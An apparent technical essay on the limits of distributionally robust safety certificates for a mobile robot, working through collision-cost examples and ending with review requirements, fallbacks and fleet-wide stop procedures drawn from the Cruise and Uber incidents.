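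Suppose the robot had contacts in 14% of training episodes on wet floors and 4% of those on dry floors. Wet floors made up 10% of episodes, so the overall contact rate was 5%. The designer knows that 20% of episodes at the new site will be on wet floors. The method doubles the weight of the wet-floor episodes and leaves the outcomes on each type of floor unchanged, which gives a contact rate of 6% and an expected cost of 0.6.

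If the new floor is also more slippery, and 0.5% of wet episodes end in a collision, the true expected cost is 1.6. The designer predicted the share of wet floors correctly but wrongly assumed that nothing else would change. Requiring a collision probability of at least 0.001 doesn't fix this, because every distribution that meets the requirement is infinitely far from the training data, so none of them is closest.

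Sutter and colleagues tested the method in cases where the knowledge was reliable. In one experiment, they trained a heart-disease classifier on 20 patients drawn from the oldest fifth of the men in a dataset. They also gave the method the averages for all 303 patients, accurate to within 0.001. At some radii, it classified patients about as well as ordinary logistic regression trained on the full dataset. In another experiment, they estimated the cost of a new inventory policy from data collected under an old one. Both policies and the transition probabilities were known, so the method had an exact description of the shift. At small radii, its estimates were more accurate than those from standard reweighting. These results show how much correct knowledge can help, but neither experiment tested what happens when the knowledge is wrong.

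### Continuity outside the set

With a Wasserstein set, a small error in the radius can do little harm because the expected cost doesn't jump at the edge of the set. With the robot's outcomes at positions 0, 1 and 5, it rises by at most 247.5 per unit of Wasserstein distance. *Globalized distributionally robust optimization problems under the moment-based framework* (Ding, Huang and Wang, 2020) builds this idea into the constraint by allowing violations that depend on how far the true distribution is from an inner set. In its portfolio test, this produced less conservative decisions than ordinary robust optimization. Robust satisficing uses a similar trade-off between loss and distance.

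These limits are useful near the set but not far from it. For example, moving 0.02 of probability from "safe" to "severe collision" covers a distance of 0.1, which gives a continuity bound of 0.5 + 24.75 = 25.25. The true cost of 20.5 is below that bound but almost 15 times the budget.

The bound also depends on which outcomes are listed. An engineer might add a fall down a staircase, at position 10 with a cost of 10,000. Turning a collision into a fall then raises the cost by 1,800 per unit of distance, so the old limit of 247.5 holds only for the list without the fall. For a Kullback-Leibler set, continuity provides no finite limit on the cost of an unseen outcome.

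### What a reviewer should require

Someone who has to approve the robot should start with the values at which the certificate fails. If everything else stays as in training, the example action exceeds its budget when the collision probability is above 0.0009, the contact rate is above 14% or the average cost of a contact is above 28. The designer should provide the following for review:

- the ambiguity set, its radius, the source of the nominal model, and whether the worst case is exact or an estimate from a neural network
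- every outcome with its cost, including those with zero nominal probability, and the worst case after adding each of them
- results from tests that people outside the design team chose, with combined shifts and hazards that are not on the list
- an estimate of the remaining risk from unlisted hazards, with its evidence
- the measurements that would withdraw the certificate, and the person responsible for stopping the robot

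Car makers already have a standard with similar requirements. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise from the intended design of a driving system. Manufacturers must define acceptable levels of remaining risk and show that the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios doesn't exceed them. After release, they must monitor whether their original estimate was accurate.

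The reviewer should also ask for a fallback that works without the model, such as a lower top speed, which reduces the harm from a collision whatever the cause. If the cost of a collision is proportional to kinetic energy, halving the robot's speed lowers that cost from 1,000 to 250. With contacts unchanged, the action then stays within budget up to a collision probability of 0.0036 instead of 0.0009. A run-time filter can also help, but it may miss the same hazards as the policy if it relies on the same sensors and state description.

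Fallbacks need their own tests. Cruise's car was carrying out a manoeuvre meant to reduce risk when it dragged the pedestrian. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed approval from a remote operator before moving again. In the Uber crash, the main fallback was the operator in the driver's seat. When the software detected the emergency, it held back braking for one second to avoid reacting to false alarms, and it didn't alert her when that second began. She had been looking down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. A test of a human fallback should therefore measure how quickly a distracted operator takes over when given the same alerts as in normal use.

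The company needs a way to stop every robot at once after a serious failure, because all of them run the same policy. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) argues that a good safety culture requires processes for grounding a fleet of automated vehicles until the company has dealt with the problem. After a severe collision, the example robot's designer should stop the action at all sites, add the new hazard and its cost to the model, and recompute the worst case. The action should resume only at sites where it passes the new calculation and the evidence supports the new limits.
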